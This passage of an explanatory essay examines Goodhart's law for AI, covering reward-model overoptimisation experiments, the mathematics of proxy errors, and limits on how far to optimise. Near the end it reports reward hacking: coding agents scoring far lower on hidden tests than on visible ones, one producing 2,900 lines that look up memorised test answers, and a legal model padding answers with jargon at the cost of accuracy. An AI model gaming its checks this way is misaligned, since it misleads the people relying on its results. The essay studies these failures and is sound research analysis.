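The fraction is one half, so an option that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2, and one that scores 5 has an expected true value of 2.5. The scores overstate the expected true values, but picking the top score is still the best choice. Read literally, Strathern's sentence is false here, because the measure has become a target and is still a good measure.

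The sentence still has some support. The correlation between score and true value is 0.71 across all options, but only about 0.30 among the top 1% of scores. The scores are therefore much less useful to someone choosing among high scorers, like Strathern's reader of degree certificates. But the top 1% have an average true value of about 1.9, compared with zero for all options. Yudkowsky says that choosing the highest score works in the normal case, and admits that nobody had convincingly worked out the exact conditions for the curse.

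### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of overstatement regressional. It is the simplest of their four variants, and they say it "cannot be avoided", because anyone who selects for high scores on an inexact measure also selects for its errors. But on its own it doesn't make results on the true goal worse.

In the extremal variant, optimisation pushes the system into conditions where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for. Its readings may predict damage well in ordinary weather but badly in a hurricane. A machine learning model can fail in the same way if it fits a simple curve to its training data and is then used on cases far outside that data.

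The causal variant comes from acting on the world, and it can occur even when the original relationship was perfectly understood. For example, a planner may use a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, but enough windmills in one place slow the wind. Similarly, if a teacher raises pupils' marks directly, the marks no longer reflect what the pupils know, even though the pupils know no less than before.

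The adversarial variant requires a second party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate it with the story, perhaps a legend, of British officials in India who paid a reward for dead cobras. People bred cobras to collect the reward, and the officials did end up further from their true goal, with more cobras than before.

An AI system could show several of these mechanisms at once. To find out how much damage they do together, someone had to measure the true goal while optimising the proxy.

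### An experiment with a stand-in for people

Gao and colleagues did this in 2022 with language models from the GPT-3 series. Paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) instead. They called it the "gold" model and treated its score as the true goal. They used it to label the preferred answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then used most of these labels to train proxies, which were smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

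They then optimised against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, they generated *n* answers with a language model and kept the one the proxy scored highest. In reinforcement learning, they trained the language model itself to make high-scoring answers more likely.

To measure how much optimisation had taken place, they used *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the optimised model's answers with the starting model's. For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is zero when *n* is 1. They found that the gold score *R*, counted from zero at the start, followed these curves:

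- best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(*a* − *bd*)
- reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*)

The constant *a* governs the early gains and *b* the later losses. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b*. With the invented values *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, the peak is at *d* = 2:

| Distance *d* | Answers to choose from (*n*) | Gold score *R* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | about 150 | 1.00 |
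| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0 |

Choosing from 22,000 answers is then no better than choosing from six, and choosing from 24 million gives no gain at all. The curve for reinforcement learning also rises and then falls, but reinforcement learning moves the model much further from where it started for the same gain. *b* was smaller with larger proxies.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results only up to *n* = 1,000. They then tested it up to *n* = 60,000, and it predicted the new results well. This is much better evidence for the formula than if they had fitted it to all the results afterwards.

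They also tested a common safeguard, a penalty during reinforcement learning for moving away from the starting model. The penalty made the gold score level off earlier, but at any distance from the starting model the score was no higher than without it. Stopping training early would have had the same effect. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

If the proxy's errors had been normal and independent of quality, the gold score should have kept rising with the proxy score, as in the example with 4 and 2. It fell instead, so either the errors had some other distribution or another variant was involved. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the fall to the extremal variant. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

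The experiment supports both overstatement and decline, but only as measured by another model, the gold model. That model is also an imperfect measure of what people want, and the experiment can't show how far the two differ. It also didn't test the adversarial variant, because Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately.

### How often does the true goal fall?

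The sentence is true of AI systems less often than the usual drawing of a rising and falling curve suggests. Karwowski and colleagues generated small artificial environments, such as grids for an agent to cross, and gave each a true reward and a series of proxies at varying distances from it. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. They call the effect common but "not universal", which seems right.

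The pattern also appears in language models newer than GPT-3. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories, using other language models as judges. A larger judge, used as the gold standard, rated the stories on an Elo scale, the kind used for chess players. One model, whose judge had been specially trained for the task, peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by the end. Another model, trained with a version of the same judge that lacked the special training, ended at 542.

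Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories than judges that answered at once. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that answered at once produced the better writers. A measure's accuracy before it becomes a target is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as one. Raychev and colleagues relied on a learned gold standard that agreed with readers' votes 79% of the time, and this agreement was measured only on stories written by people.

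*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model trained on a proxy reward and tested on questions with right and wrong answers. As the proxy reward rose during training, the model's answers became longer and used more citations and legal jargon. Of 320 test questions, it got 141 wrong that it had got right before training, and only 4 right that it had got wrong. Training on the proxy therefore lowered its accuracy by 43 percentage points.

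### When should we expect a decline?

In 2022 the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed a "strong version of Goodhart's law", in which optimising a measure effectively enough makes the thing it is meant to measure get worse. He modelled this on overfitting, in which a system keeps improving on its training examples while getting worse on new ones.

He objects that Goodhart's curse explains only why the gap between proxy and goal grows, which can happen while both rise. The objection holds when errors are independent of the true value. A better option is then always at least as likely as a worse one to pass any cut-off, so selection can't lower the average true value. But in Yudkowsky's ten actions, the errors are largest for the worst options, and the curse does produce an absolute loss.

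Sohl-Dickstein's own explanation also allows exceptions. He fits curves to ten data points with models of 4, 10 and 10,000 parameters. The 10-parameter model can match the points only by swinging wildly between them, while the 10,000-parameter model matches them and stays smooth. Adding parameters can therefore either cause the swings or remove them.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked out how the answer depends on the proxy's errors, especially on the "tail" of their distribution, which is how common very large errors are. An error ten times the typical size practically never happens in a normal distribution, but occasionally happens in a heavy-tailed one, such as a power law. They model selection by keeping only the options that score above a threshold, then raising the threshold. In a 2025 follow-up, Majka and El-Mhamdi also allow the errors to depend on the true goal.

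| True goal | Errors | What happens to the goal as the bar rises |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
| Bounded | Exponential, independent | Rises, then levels off |
| Bounded | Power law, independent | Rises, then falls back to the unselected average |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail, independent | Keeps rising |
| Exponential | Heavy-tailed, usually larger when the goal is low | Ends at its minimum |

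The power-law result holds for a bounded goal because, once the bar is higher than any possible true value, an option can pass only with the help of a large error. If the bar is high enough, nearly everything that passes does so because of an unusually large error, and its true value is close to that of an option picked at random.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call the law weak if further optimisation is useless and strong if it is harmful, in which case the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scorers. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) reserve "strong" for cases where the goal falls to its minimum, so a bounded goal with power-law errors is strong by the 2024 definition but weak by the 2025 one. They call the case with normal distributions benign, because the correlation among top scorers shrinks to zero while the goal keeps rising.

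The 2024 paper draws a rough rule from the heavy-tailed cases. If a measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, selecting more narrowly than the top 49% can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. The rule doesn't apply to normally distributed errors, but developers rarely know what the tail of their proxy's errors looks like, so a high correlation in testing is weak evidence that a proxy is safe to optimise hard.

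### How far to optimise

Most of these results favour moderate optimisation, but they don't say where to stop. Aouad and colleagues tie the answer to the amount of data behind the proxy. If *M* is the number of comparisons used to train it and *K* the permitted KL divergence from the starting model, they find that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*)

Moving further from the starting model stops helping once *K* reaches about log *M*, and going beyond that risks overoptimization. More data raises the limit slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log *M* by only about 40%.

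They proved limits of this form for normally distributed rewards and then tested the dependence on *M* with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The formula accounted for about 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score. The tests selected or reweighted answers that a model had already written. Nobody has yet shown that the formula holds when training changes the model itself or when humans judge the answers.

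In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy prove that, in their model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. They present this as a formal version of Goodhart's law, which they state in Strathern's words. They also prove a companion result, "Goldilocks' Law", that even a proxy with little information can improve on the status quo if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

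### Coding agents and their tests

Coding agents, which write and revise software largely on their own, now provide a practical way to test the sentence. Their proxy is usually a set of automated tests. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave frontier agents 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the same features worked together, as the written specification required. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test would check both in one query.

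Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored close to full marks on the visible tests but about 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. In the most blatant case in the study, an agent asked to write a compiler produced 2,900 lines of code that looked up memorised answers to the visible tests.

Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking. That is too broad, because an agent that tries to make its features work together and fails will also have a gap. The gap is solid evidence that the visible test scores overstated how well the software worked, but it doesn't show that optimising for the tests made the software worse. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but nearly all the models scored almost the same on the visible tests, so a developer who saw only those scores could not have told the stronger models from the weaker ones.
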